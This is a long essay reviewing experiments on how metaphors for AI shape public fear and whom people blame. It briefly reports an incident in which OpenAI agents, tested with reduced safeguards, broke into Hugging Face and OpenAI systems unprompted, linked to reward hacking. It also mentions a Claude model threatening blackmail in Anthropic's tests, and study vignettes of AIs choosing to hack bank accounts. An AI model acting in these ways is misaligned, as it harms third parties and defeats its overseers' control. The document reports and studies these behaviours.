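In the language of creatures, the story might become "A swarm escaped from OpenAI and raided Hugging Face." This version correctly suggests that no person picked the target. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents taking dangerous actions "that no human directed". But the sentence presents OpenAI only as the place the swarm escaped from, so readers could easily think the company was the first victim. That is partly right, since the agents also broke into some of OpenAI's own systems, and this partial truth makes the company's part in setting up the test even easier to miss.

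A ghost version could read, "Echoes of everything people have written about heists and comradeship acted out a break-in at Hugging Face." This explains why the agents' messages sound like letters from the trenches, which puzzled many readers. It explains the break-in less well. Olson reports that OpenAI's investigation pointed to reward hacking, the same fault that kept Clark's boat circling for points, and to extreme persistence on difficult tasks. Those are more likely to come from training by reward than from old stories. The ghost version also includes nobody who could be responsible. It leaves out the company and treats the agents as mere echoes, so any blame seems to fall on humanity as a whole for writing so many heist stories.

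In the language of tools, the sentence becomes "OpenAI ran hacking software with its safeguards turned down, and the software broke into Hugging Face." This is the only one of the three versions in which the company does anything. The researcher Matthew Kenney, tired of the argument, wrote more bluntly that "OpenAI built a system that hacked" Hugging Face. But readers who know only the tool version may imagine an ordinary program with a fault, and expect engineers to find and fix it. They would not guess that the software found the target itself, or that many agents with separate tasks joined in. Shortening the sentence further, to "OpenAI hacked Hugging Face", turns it into an accusation that the company did it on purpose, for which there is no evidence.

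Altman's "We had a significant security incident" is vaguer than any of these. It doesn't mention anyone breaking in, and it could also describe a stolen laptop.

A fair version needs both the company and the models as subjects: "OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, and the models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to." That is too long for most headlines. OpenAI's post of 26 August contains all of this, but in separate places. In the opening summary, OpenAI describes the models as "operating under reduced safeguards" without saying who reduced them. Much further down, where it explains how it runs such tests, it writes that "we did not enable the same level of safeguards" as in the products it sells.

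## Do the words change how dangerous AI seems?

Someone who reads that a swarm escaped from OpenAI may be more frightened than someone who reads that OpenAI's software broke into another company. A survey like that of Cheng and colleagues can't show whether people's images of AI shape their opinions or only reflect them. An experiment can, because researchers randomly assign which version each person reads. If the groups are large and their answers differ clearly, the likely cause is what they read.

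The best-studied test of whether metaphors shape opinion concerns crime rather than AI, and the dispute over it gives an idea of how much a single word can influence people's views.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The statistics were the same in both versions. Asked what Addison should do, 74 percent of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or more jails, compared with 56 percent of the virus group. Most of the others wanted to reform schools or reduce poverty.

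The researchers had predicted this by asking 28 other people what a city should do about a real beast or a real virus. Everyone wanted to catch the beast and then cage or kill it, and everyone wanted to trace the virus and stop it spreading. The students' ideas about crime leaned the same way.

Four more experiments looked at how this works. In one, the two versions of the report differed by a single noun ("Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus"), and the gap barely shrank. In another, people thought of a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report with no such noun in it. There was no gap, so merely having beasts in mind was not enough. In a third, people said which part of the problem they would investigate before giving advice, and those who had read "beast" more often chose the police or the prisons. In the fourth, the noun came in the last sentence of the report instead of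 the first, and it had no effect, although readers had seen it only moments before.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor affects how readers interpret the sentences that follow. The crime report they gave participants said that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which could describe an immune system or a line of guards, so readers could understand it through the image they already had in mind. If this conclusion is right, "went rogue" should influence readers more in a headline than in a closing paragraph.

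Only 3 to 15 percent of readers, depending on the experiment, named the metaphor as their main influence. Most named the statistics. Changing the noun shifted support for enforcement by 18 to 22 points, whereas Republicans favoured enforcement only 8 points more often than other people did.

### The failed replications

Thibodeau and Boroditsky found the effect again in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), where readers chose from a list of measures instead of writing their own. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers repeated that study in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014) and did not find the effect. They asked people to rank five measures: more street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform, jobs and welfare, and neighbourhood watch programmes. They added a version that called crime "a problem", and versions without phrases such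 as "defense systems" that might support either metaphor.

They ran the experiment with 253 people in the Netherlands and then with 259, 252 and 1,026 people in the United States. The last group was so large because they had calculated that an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect required at least 967 people. The noun made no difference in any of the four experiments. In the largest, 56 percent of those who read "problem" put an enforcement measure first, slightly more than in either metaphor group.

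In the first two experiments, Steen and colleagues asked for preferences before and after the reading, and scored each person from 0 to 2 for the number of enforcement measures among their top two. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the United States, whichever noun people had read. Steen and colleagues suggested that reading about a crime wave makes people want tougher policing however the writer describes it. That is plausible, though the earlier question was about the country's ten largest cities and the later one was about a single city in trouble.

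Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion had shifted. On a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), people rated neighbourhood watch programmes at 59 in 2011 but at 37 by 2014. Steen and colleagues had followed the old coding and counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement. Thibodeau and Boroditsky counted it as reform, pooled part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with a new one of their own, and found the effect again, now about 4 points.

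This reply is a little convenient. The new coding is based on a separate survey, which counts in its favor, but nearly all of the effect came from the one option whose category had changed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky evidently saw the problem, because they ran another experiment without that option. They asked 521 people to choose between more patrols and better schools, and 61.0 percent of the beast group chose patrols, compared with 53.4 percent of the virus group.

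| Experiment | Readers | Enforcement after "beast" | Enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011: several metaphorical phrases | 485 | 74% | 56% |
| 2011: one noun | 253 | 71% | 54% |
| 2011: synonym task, then a report without the noun | 235 | 64% | 65% |
| 2011: noun first, choice of what to investigate | 178 | 40% | 22% |
| 2011: noun last, choice of what to investigate | 172 | 31% | 36% |
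| Steen and colleagues, 2014: first choice among five measures | 697 | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015: pooled data, new coding | 876 | 34% | 30% |
| 2015: patrols or schools | 521 | 61% | 53% |

Even that last result is less secure than it looks. Thibodeau and Boroditsky called it significant after comparing the share of all choices that matched the metaphor, 54.4 percent, with 50 percent. Comparing the two groups directly is a fairer test, because most people preferred patrols whichever metaphor they read. With about 260 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 7.6 points or more in either direction about 8 times in 100, and psychologists usually want that figure below 5.

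Political party also now makes more difference than the metaphor, a reversal of the earlier result. In the 2015 experiment, 70.7 percent of Republicans and 48.8 percent of Democrats chose patrols, a gap almost three times as large as the one between the metaphors. A single noun probably shifts opinion about crime by a few percentage points, but it is unlikely to outweigh a reader's politics.

### Words and plots

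*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) is a meta-analysis, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. It covers 91 studies of political messages, with 34,783 participants in all. It includes dissertations and conference papers because journals tend to favour positive results, which would make an average of published work alone too high. Messages with metaphors influenced beliefs and attitudes more than messages without them. *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022) describes the effects in this and two other meta-analyses as small and very uneven. Some metaphors persuaded people, others did nothing, and a few made a text less persuasive.

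Brugman and colleagues also separated metaphorical words from metaphorical ideas. A report that describes "casualties" of the euro crisis uses the words of war. A report on an election that covers only who is ahead treats it as a race, even if it never mentions running. Both had an effect, but the ideas had a larger one.

One likely reason is that a different idea brings different facts with it. An election report that follows the polls leaves out the candidates' tax plans, so its readers learn different facts as well as picturing the election differently. In the same way, an article could tell the Hugging Face break-in as an escape, with walls, a hunt and a recapture, and never mention who had loosened the safeguards. Removing the word "monster" from that article while keeping the escape story would probably change very little.

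How fresh a metaphor is may matter too. For their experiments, Ahrens and colleagues wrote a newspaper opinion piece arguing that the United Nations should step in between two invented countries. Depending on the version, it said a whole region would be "trapped" (a stock metaphor), "entangled" (a fresher one) or "involved" (literal) in war. In the first experiment, with 331 people, readers of the "entangled" version rated the article as better written and more believable than readers of the "involved" version did (5.63 against 5.28 on a seven-point scale). This indirectly made them somewhat more favourable to its proposal, but when asked directly whether the UN should send troops, they scored 5.36 against 5.27.

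The shoggoth is a very fresh metaphor, and it may appeal to people because it makes an explanation of chatbots more enjoyable to read. People who enjoy an explanation are more inclined to accept it. But the two later experiments, which used shorter articles, did not exactly repeat the first result. In those experiments, fresh metaphors worked through readers' enjoyment of the text, not their judgement of its quality.

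### Pandora's box and other warnings about AI

Experiments on AI have mostly compared whole messages. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman and colleagues, 2021) compared two in a nationally representative American survey. Some people read a text that presented AI as "social progress", and others read one that presented it as "Pandora's box", which in Greek myth releases troubles that nobody can put back. The first group expressed more support for AI on questions about developing, funding and banning it. The hopeful text may have raised support, the gloomy one may have lowered it, or both.

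Bingaman and colleagues also varied the pictures, showing people virtual assistants, personal robots, menacing AIs from films or no picture at all. The frightening pictures made no difference by themselves, but the pictures did change how well the texts worked. The study dates from before ChatGPT, when many people knew AI mainly from films and their phones.

Later experiments have the same general design. In a 2025 study by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen in *Science Communication*, cited by Hou and colleagues (whose own study is described below), Americans read articles about either the benefits or the risks of AI, and what they read affected their support for developing it. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested positive and negative messages about AI and the environment on 2,142 Americans. The positive messages made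 people more optimistic, more willing to subsidise AI-based technology and less willing to regulate it.

The largest of these studies tested whether talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from the harm AI does now. In three preregistered experiments, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues at the University of Zurich showed 10,800 people in the United States and Britain news headlines about catastrophe, about present harms such as bias and disinformation, or about benefits. According to Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today's AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes*, the catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. People were much more concerned about present harms throughout.

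That is good evidence against the distraction argument as a claim about what ordinary readers feel. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where space and time are limited and one subject can push out another. It also doesn't answer Anil Seth's objection to Patel's agent civilizations, that a gripping story about AI can draw attention away from a company's carelessness in the same event.

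All of these experiments show that people can be persuaded about AI, but they don't show how much the metaphors contribute. A text about Pandora's box gives reasons to be afraid as well as an image, and a headline about extinction makes a claim about the future. Measuring what the image adds requires keeping the claims the same and changing only the wording.

### The same articles in two kinds of language

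Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of anthropomorphic language in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans without any computer science training through Prolific. Each person answered a set of questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. A short test followed each article, and the researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right, which left 815 of the 900 people.

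The researchers chose the reading from published articles that were neither for nor against AI. One set explained language models and included a feature from *MIT Technology Review* and OpenAI's announcement of o1-preview. Another set explained recommendation systems, which choose what to show people on Netflix or Amazon. The researchers edited each set into two versions with the same content.

In one version of the language-model articles, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do"; in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Hou and colleagues replaced verbs that suggest a person, so that a model "outputs an answer" instead of answering. They also stopped presenting the system as the one acting, so that recommendation systems that influence what people buy became systems that companies use to influence what people buy. Bender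 and Inie ask writers to make nearly the same changes.

The questions covered five topics:

- who is responsible when AI causes harm
- whether people could lose control of AI
- whether AI will replace human workers
- how well testing can make AI safe
- whether AI is good or bad for society overall

Several of these had more than one part, so there were 13 measures in all. For each measure, Hou and colleagues compared how much the two groups' answers had changed from the first set to the second.

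The results were reported as Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data than another. Here, the hypotheses were that the wording had no effect and that it had some effect, with possible sizes spread over a plausible range. A factor of 3 in favour of no effect means that the data were three times as likely if the wording had no effect than if it had some effect. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent, and it can also show that the data are inconclusive.

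When the researchers combined both subjects, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other, which asked whether AI will be as good as human teachers. The wording made no noticeable difference to how readers divided responsibility among the user, the developer and the AI system, or to how they judged AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues mention two earlier studies that also found no overall effect of human or trusting language on how people judged AI products.

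The results for language models alone were less clear. Seven measures favoured no effect, the one about teachers weakly favoured an effect, and the other five were inconclusive, including loss of control, the measure closest to the fear in monster and alien stories. So the experiment gives good reason to doubt that describing AI in human terms has a large effect on opinion about AI in general. It gives weaker evidence on whether reading that a chatbot "thinks" makes people more afraid of losing control of chatbots.

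The effect may have been small because participants already had firm ideas about AI. Most had used a chatbot, and about 41 percent dealt with AI systems often or very often. Steen and colleagues raised a similar possibility about crime. Perhaps a metaphor only matters when readers need it to understand the subject. People may also translate as they read. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every day can read that it "outputs an answer" and think that it answers.

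### The alarming articles

Hou and colleagues gave a fifth group of 97 people extracts from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article on Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and a report by Anthropic on experiments in which its model Claude threatened to expose an executive's affair. One passage warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. They included this group to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind at all.

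After reading the articles, the group became much more negative about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. It also became less confident that testing can make AI safe, with a factor of about 37. The articles did not change how much responsibility people put on users and developers, or whether they expected AI to replace workers. The result for loss of control was again inconclusive, which is odd because the group had just read several pages about it.

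The change in questions may explain this result. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about responsibility, control and testing before and after the reading. Before it, the questions on control included the statement that AI systems can influence people's opinions, which hardly anyone would dispute. Afterwards, they included the statement that people may no longer be able to turn advanced AI off. Agreement would tend to drop from the first set to the second even without the reading, which could hide a real increase in fear.

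The same problem affects the result on testing in the other direction, since the later questions may have been harder to answer hopefully. This matters much less in the main experiment, because the groups that read the two kinds of wording faced the same change of questions, so its effect cancels out when the researchers compare them. The question about AI's effect on society was identical both times, so that result doesn't have this problem, and it showed the largest change.

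Before and after reading, each participant also described a picture of a chatbot conversation in a few sentences. Hou and colleagues used a language model to count the phrases that described the chatbot in human terms, and checked a sample of 100 by hand. The count rose after the alarming articles. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was only 2.7, and in the next paragraph they call a factor of 2.9 weak. The picture was also a different one the second time. Frightening stories, such as Anthropic's account of a model that threatens blackmail, may well teach people to write about AI as a character, but this experiment is only weak evidence that they do.

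By contrast, reading neutral articles that described AI in human terms did not make people use more of that wording themselves. For language models, the evidence against any difference was fairly strong (a Bayes factor of 18).

### How small an effect could hide

Hou and colleagues had 366 people in the two groups that read human wording and 352 in the two that didn't. How much their finding of no effect tells us depends on how small a difference a sample of that size could reliably detect.

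The usual unit is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. Suppose first that the researchers had asked their questions only once, after the reading. The uncertainty in the difference between two group averages, in standard deviations, is then

√(1/366 + 1/352) ≈ 0.075.

A real difference would have to be about 0.21 standard deviations for the experiment to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. That is about 2.8 times the standard error of 0.075. (The 2.8 is 1.96 for the 5 percent risk plus 0.84 for the 80 percent chance.) For the language-model articles alone, with 175 and 162 readers, the difference would have to be about 0.31.

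On a yes-or-no question, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would raise support from 50 to 60 percent. Smaller effects can decide elections. The 7.6-point gap in support for patrols between the beast and virus metaphors is about 0.15 standard deviations, and an experiment with groups of 366 and 352 people would detect a gap of that size only about half the time.

Asking people both before and after can make much smaller differences detectable, because it removes the differences between people that were there from the start. Someone who has always disliked AI gives a low score both times, so subtracting one from the other leaves only the change. Compared with asking only afterward, the smallest detectable difference is multiplied by √(2(1 − *r*)), where *r* is the correlation between people's first and second answers.

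| Correlation between first and second answers | Multiplier | Smallest difference reliably detected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.25 |

If people answer the same question twice within an hour, a correlation of 0.8 between their answers is plausible, and the experiment could then detect a difference of about 0.13. The correlation was probably that high for the question about AI's effect on society. But the questions on control, responsibility and testing changed between the two rounds, which lowers the correlation. If it falls below 0.5, subtracting the first answer adds more noise than it removes. Researchers can avoid that loss by using the first answer to predict the second instead of subtracting it, in which case the multiplier is √(1 − *r*²) and never exceeds 1. So the experiment was better at detecting a change in people's general attitude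 to AI than a change in their fear of losing control.

A Bayes factor that favours no effect is evidence against effects of the size the researchers thought plausible, but it cannot rule out much smaller ones, because an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would produce almost the same data as no effect. Hou and colleagues got much the same results when they tried wider and narrower ranges of plausible effects. They acknowledge that a smaller effect may exist, and that it could matter if millions of people encountered such language every day.

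Nobody in these experiments read about AI for more than one session. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's 2011 study suggests how a small effect could build up, because its readers looked for information that suited the metaphor they had been given. Someone who starts out thinking of AI as a monster might click on more stories about escapes. The effect could also fade, because people who meet a metaphor every day may stop noticing it or learn to discount it.

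### Alien, monster, ghost and tool

None of the AI experiments described so far compares the four images. Pandora's box comes closest to the monster, and Hou and colleagues' plainer wording comes closest to the tool, but they come from different studies with different questions. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a larger search for better ways to talk about AI. Between December 2022 and August 2024, the institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, tested ideas on 8,255 Americans in short interviews, group discussions and survey experiments. Its researchers first listed what a good frame would have to do, then came up with candidates, including metaphors.

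A direct comparison would not be hard to design, but the main obstacle is the number of people it would need. People could read accounts of the Hugging Face break-in that differ only in one noun in the first sentence, then say how dangerous they think AI is. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, or 5 percentage points on a question that splits people evenly, would take nearly 1,600 people per group. Testing four metaphors and a plain version would take about 7,800, almost ten times as many as Hou and colleagues had. Asking each person the same questions before and after reading would reduce that to about 3,100, if the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.8.

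An experiment comparing metaphors for AI would have trouble finding a neutral term to compare them against. In 2014, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had people rate "beast", "virus", "problem" and "horrific problem", and argued from the results that no literal word is a neutral substitute for a metaphor, because changing the word also changes how vivid and serious the matter sounds. "System" and "program" would raise the same difficulty for AI. "Monster" is also a more frightening word than "tool", so a difference between the groups given those words might show only that people react to frightening words.

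Beast and virus were a useful pair to compare because both are threatening but call for different responses. Monster and alien are the nearest equivalent for AI. People who read "monster" would be expected to want the AI confined or its maker held responsible, while those who read "alien" would be expected to want it studied before it is released to the public. If the two groups were equally frightened but chose different remedies, the metaphors would be affecting more than how dangerous AI seems.

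## Do the words change whom people hold responsible?

People who think of AI as a creature may blame the creature for what it does. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies this worry to law and policy. The phrase "AI makes a decision" combines two events, a program producing an output and a person or institution choosing to act on it. It leaves out the people who chose the data and deployed the system, so they may receive less of the blame.

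The tool metaphor could also shift blame away from a company, by placing it on the user. Researchers at the FrameWorks Institute found that Americans tend to see technology as an objective product that exists to make life easier. When it does harm, they blame the person using it rather than the company that made it, so they want to control "bad actors" and see less need to regulate the industry. Altman made a mild version of this argument to senators in 2023, when he pointed out that a user could check a polling place invented by ChatGPT before posting it.

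Both worries assume that when one party gets more blame, another gets less. That turns out to be only partly true.

### An artist or a paintbrush

In October 2018 Christie's sold a portrait called *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. A program trained on old paintings had generated the image, apparently using code that a 19-year-old artist, Robbie Barrat, had put online. A Paris art collective, Obvious, had selected and printed it. Christie's announced that the portrait was "not the product of a human mind". Obvious kept the money, and Barrat got none.

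Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, based an experiment on the case, with about 320 people. Some read about an AI that a human artist used as a tool, and others about an AI artist that acted by itself. In some versions the picture sold at a prestigious auction, and in others it broke copyright law and drew a fine. Participants rated how responsible the AI and four human parties were: the artist who trained the program, the curator who chose the picture, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose work the program learned from. They also divided $400,000 of prize money or fines among the humans.

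Describing the AI as an agent raised the responsibility people assigned to it by about 0.3 standard deviations. It also raised the technologist's by about 0.35 and lowered the artist's by about 0.4. (These sizes are estimated from the published test statistics, assuming two equal groups.) The division of money shifted more, by about 0.6 away from the artist and 0.5 towards the technologist.

Participants who read the creature version did hold the person who used the system less responsible, but they held the person who built it more responsible. The tool version had the opposite effect, which supports the FrameWorks Institute's concern more than Brookings'. Neither version came close to clearing the humans, and participants held the artist most accountable in both.

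The AI artist in one story also did things that the AI tool in the other did not. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore cannot separate the effect of human-like language from that of human-like behaviour.

### Dr. A.I.

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) tested the worry about companies more directly. They gave 122 students a story about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot that recommends a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people end up in hospital and one dies. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended" the cure. In the other, a company creates the chatbot, and the recommendation "was generated by" the chatbot. The students rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the company, the AI and the patients each were.

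The average responsibility scores hardly changed. The company scored 72 when the wording described the chatbot as acting and 69 when it didn't, a small difference in the opposite direction from the worry that such wording shifts responsibility away from the company. The AI scored 50 and 49, respectively.

Petersen and Almor nevertheless conclude that the human-like wording made people hold the company less responsible, based on a statistical model that lets the effect of the wording vary with each student's experience of AI. No single figure from such a model describes everyone, and the averages lean the other way, so the result looks too fragile to support their warning that even experienced people may fail to hold AI companies to account. Their other finding, that the human-like wording led students with little experience of AI to hold the AI more responsible, fits their predictions better.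 The story may also have been a poor test of whether wording shifts blame, since both versions end with the victims' families preparing to sue the company.

### Who chose the crime

People's judgments of blame seem to depend more on what the AI does in a story than on the verbs used to describe it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about an AI that hacks into bank accounts, and had them rate the blame of the user and the AI separately from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, the user averaged 87 and the AI 47. When the user had only asked the AI to make money and the AI chose to hack, the AI averaged 74 and the user 50. Giving the AI its own ambition to gain power, with the money as a means to it, hardly changed the second result.

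Participants blamed whoever had chosen the crime, but they blamed a human more than an AI for the same choice. In another version, an AI told a human to make money and the human chose to hack. That human's average rating was about 94, compared with 74 for the AI that had made the same choice.

Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story, which had either skipped security tests or ignored the results. In both cases, participants held the developer largely responsible, even though they also blamed the AI. They lowered their ratings of the user, mainly when the user had only asked for money, but their ratings of the AI stayed about the same.

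In the last variation, little changed except the description of the AI. Carro and Lagnado split it into a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. The user had still only asked for money, yet the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. The two groups took part at different times, so differences between the participants may explain some of the gap, but the gap is large. The result suggests that describing an AI's parts in more detail can make the user seem less important.

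### Blame that has nowhere to go

A court cannot make a chatbot pay damages, so any blame jurors want to put on the machine has to go to someone else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied where that blame goes by asking each of 199 Americans to act as a juror in two of four cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a bad weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. The jurors divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the company running the AI, the user and the AI itself.

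About 36 percent of the jurors gave the AI some fault in at least one case. One juror assigned 65 percent of the fault to an AI that had deleted a company's data and none to the firm behind it, because the firm "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Critics of creature language fear this kind of reasoning. Another juror also blamed the AI but noted that it could delete files only if the firm's settings allowed it.

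Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without assigning any to the AI. Three jurors who had first given identical answers about the leaked manuscript now gave very different ones.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror, second time | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
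| Another juror, second time | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| A third juror, second time | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror in the second row gave the company all of the AI's share of the fault. The juror in the third row increased the remaining parties' shares in proportion. The last juror assigned the company less fault after the AI was removed from the list than before.

When the AI was removed, 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed it moved some of its share to the victim or the user. Much of that shift is arithmetic, since removing one party and scaling up the others raises everyone else's percentage. After allowing for this, 26 of 95 judgments still moved extra blame to the victim or the user. The jurors all read the same descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show that metaphors lead people to blame machines. It does show that if metaphors have that effect, victims and users may end up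 with some of the blame.

### Seeing a mind

The evidence is mixed on whether people who see a mind in AI blame it more. Among the mock jurors, Nguyen and colleagues found that blaming the AI correlated only weakly with thinking that AI systems can plan and control themselves (0.12) and with thinking that they feel pain and pleasure (0.11), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Either correlation could be due to chance. In a separate study of the AI painter, Epstein and colleagues found that participants rated its responsibility at 4.75 if they saw it as more human than the typical participant did, and at 3.03 otherwise. Carro and Lagnado also cite a 2024 study by Joo in which seeing a mind in an AI increased the blame on it and reduced the blame on the human involved.

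The results probably differ because Epstein and colleagues asked about the AI in the story, whereas Nguyen and colleagues asked about the AI systems their jurors used every day. Two-thirds of those jurors rated everyday AI at zero for both pain and pleasure, so the ratings varied too little to show much of a relationship with blame.

### Trust

Critics of human-like language also fear that it makes people trust AI too much. In *From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this on 954 people, mostly in South Africa and Britain. The researchers included Emily Bender, one of the best-known of these critics. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal advisers or two drones, and wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product. For each pair, participants saw one product described in human-like terms and the other described plainly, and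 chose the one they would trust more.

Participants chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Human-like wording made people more likely to choose recommendation systems and personal assistants. With the legal advisers, it made them more likely to choose one product and less likely to choose the other. Many participants trusted neither product and picked the one they thought could do less harm.

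Plain wording also caused a problem its supporters had not planned for, because some participants did not realise that the plainly described products were AI. One trusted an email assistant "more than any AI" because its description mentioned automatic pattern matching instead. People who don't know that a product is AI may find it hard to judge who is responsible for it.

Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, measured both trust and blame. Their 478 participants read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and then judged three situations involving AI in cars. The label made almost no difference to how much they blamed the AI, whose blameworthiness averaged 3.50 out of 5 in the "trustworthy" group and 3.52 in the "reliable" group. The "trustworthy" group agreed more that such technology cares about people's well-being,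 but they may partly have been repeating their guidelines, which said that trustworthy AI should care about ethical norms.

### Why the results differ

In an experiment by Hou and colleagues, human-like wording in general articles about AI made no overall difference to whom readers held responsible for harms. After reading the articles, people ranked the user, the developer and the AI by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Among just the articles about language models, the evidence favoured no effect on the developer's rank but was inconclusive for the user and the AI.

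A metaphor in general prose has less opportunity to affect whom people hold responsible. Hou and colleagues' participants read that models "think" and then judged new cases that were described the same way to everyone, so they had to apply the idea to those cases themselves. Epstein and colleagues' participants judged the same AI they had just read about, in a story where its independence explained what had happened.

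How a study asks people to assign blame also matters. Rankings can miss large changes. Someone who first splits blame 70, 20 and 10 percent among the developer, user and AI, and later splits it 50, 40 and 10, would rank them in the same order both times. Separate ratings detect such changes, but they let blame for one party rise without falling for another. In the Dr. A.I. study, the average ratings of the company, the AI and the patients add up to 162, so a student could blame the AI more without blaming the company less. Only percentages, as used in the mock trials, require any increase in the AI's share to reduce someone else's.

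| Experiment | What differed | How people answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | AI painter as agent or tool | Separate ratings, and money to divide | Agent version: less on the user, more on the builder and the AI |
| Petersen and Almor | Grammar of one story | Separate ratings | Averages nearly equal; mixed results in the model |
| Carro and Lagnado | What the AI did | Separate ratings | Most blame on whoever chose the crime |
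| Dorsch and Deroy | "Trustworthy" or "reliable" | Ratings of the AI | No effect on blame |
| Hou and colleagues | Wording of general articles | Forced ranking | No effect overall |

None of these participants used the system they were judging. Epstein and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people rode in a simulated self-driving car that had an unavoidable crash. Giving the car a name and a human voice increased their trust in it and affected how they assigned responsibility for its mistakes. Someone who has talked to a chatbot for months has had far more exposure to humanlike features than a newspaper article could provide, so companies' design choices may affect blame more than journalists' wording does.

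### Telling people that AI is not conscious

The FrameWorks Institute tried to change how people picture AI by defining it. In a pilot survey, 250 people each read one of five short definitions. Of the two that worked best, one called AI "a computer process that is used for identifying patterns in large amounts of data", and the other also said that AI lacks the awareness or consciousness that humans have. Participants who read either one wrote less about AI as sentient afterward. But only 21 percent of the whole sample said their understanding had changed, and the survey had no comparison group that read no definition.

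The FrameWorks Institute later ran a larger survey experiment that included such a group. People who read about the human work behind AI, from choosing data to interpreting results, agreed less with the idea that AI doesn't need humans. Agreement fell about 4 percent with one version of the text and 6 percent with another that added a passage on human bias, though one of the two drops was only marginally significant. The institute did not ask whom people would blame for a particular harm, so this is the closest it came to measuring responsibility.

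In the FrameWorks Institute's focus groups, people who had argued that AI thinks for itself and might take over seemed reassured to hear that it isn't conscious, and began to talk about it as something people control. The institute counts this as a success, but AI's lack of consciousness is no reason for reassurance, since Wiener's bottle factory ruined its owner without being conscious. The institute also warns that people may assume a data process is objective and free of error. It therefore advises pairing the definition of AI as a data process with an account of the people involved and the biases in the data. Its guide for campaigners, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), also tells them to avoid metaphors in which AI "thinks" or "decides" on its own.

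### From agents and tools to the four images

Of the four metaphors, only "tool" has been tested by name in an experiment on responsibility. Any claim about the other three is inferred from stories in which an AI acts on its own.

Describing AI as a tool probably shifts responsibility towards the user. The AI painter is the best evidence for this. The hacking story is consistent with it, since participants put most of the blame on a user who had chosen both the goal and the method. It is an inference that the same happens when a newspaper calls ChatGPT a tool, and the null results for general prose suggest that any effect there would be small.

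Monster stories may lead people to blame companies more than critics of these stories expect. The golem and Frankenstein's creature both have makers, and participants in the AI painter study held the technologist more responsible when the painter was described as acting for itself. But that painter wasn't frightening, and nobody has tested whether people still think about the maker when the creature scares them.

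The alien metaphor leaves out AI's maker, but Carro and Lagnado's participants readily blamed the developer once the story included what the developer had done. This suggests that the word "alien" does less to shield a company from blame than leaving the company out of the article does. If an article called AI an alien mind but also explained who had skipped the safety tests, readers would probably still hold the company largely responsible.

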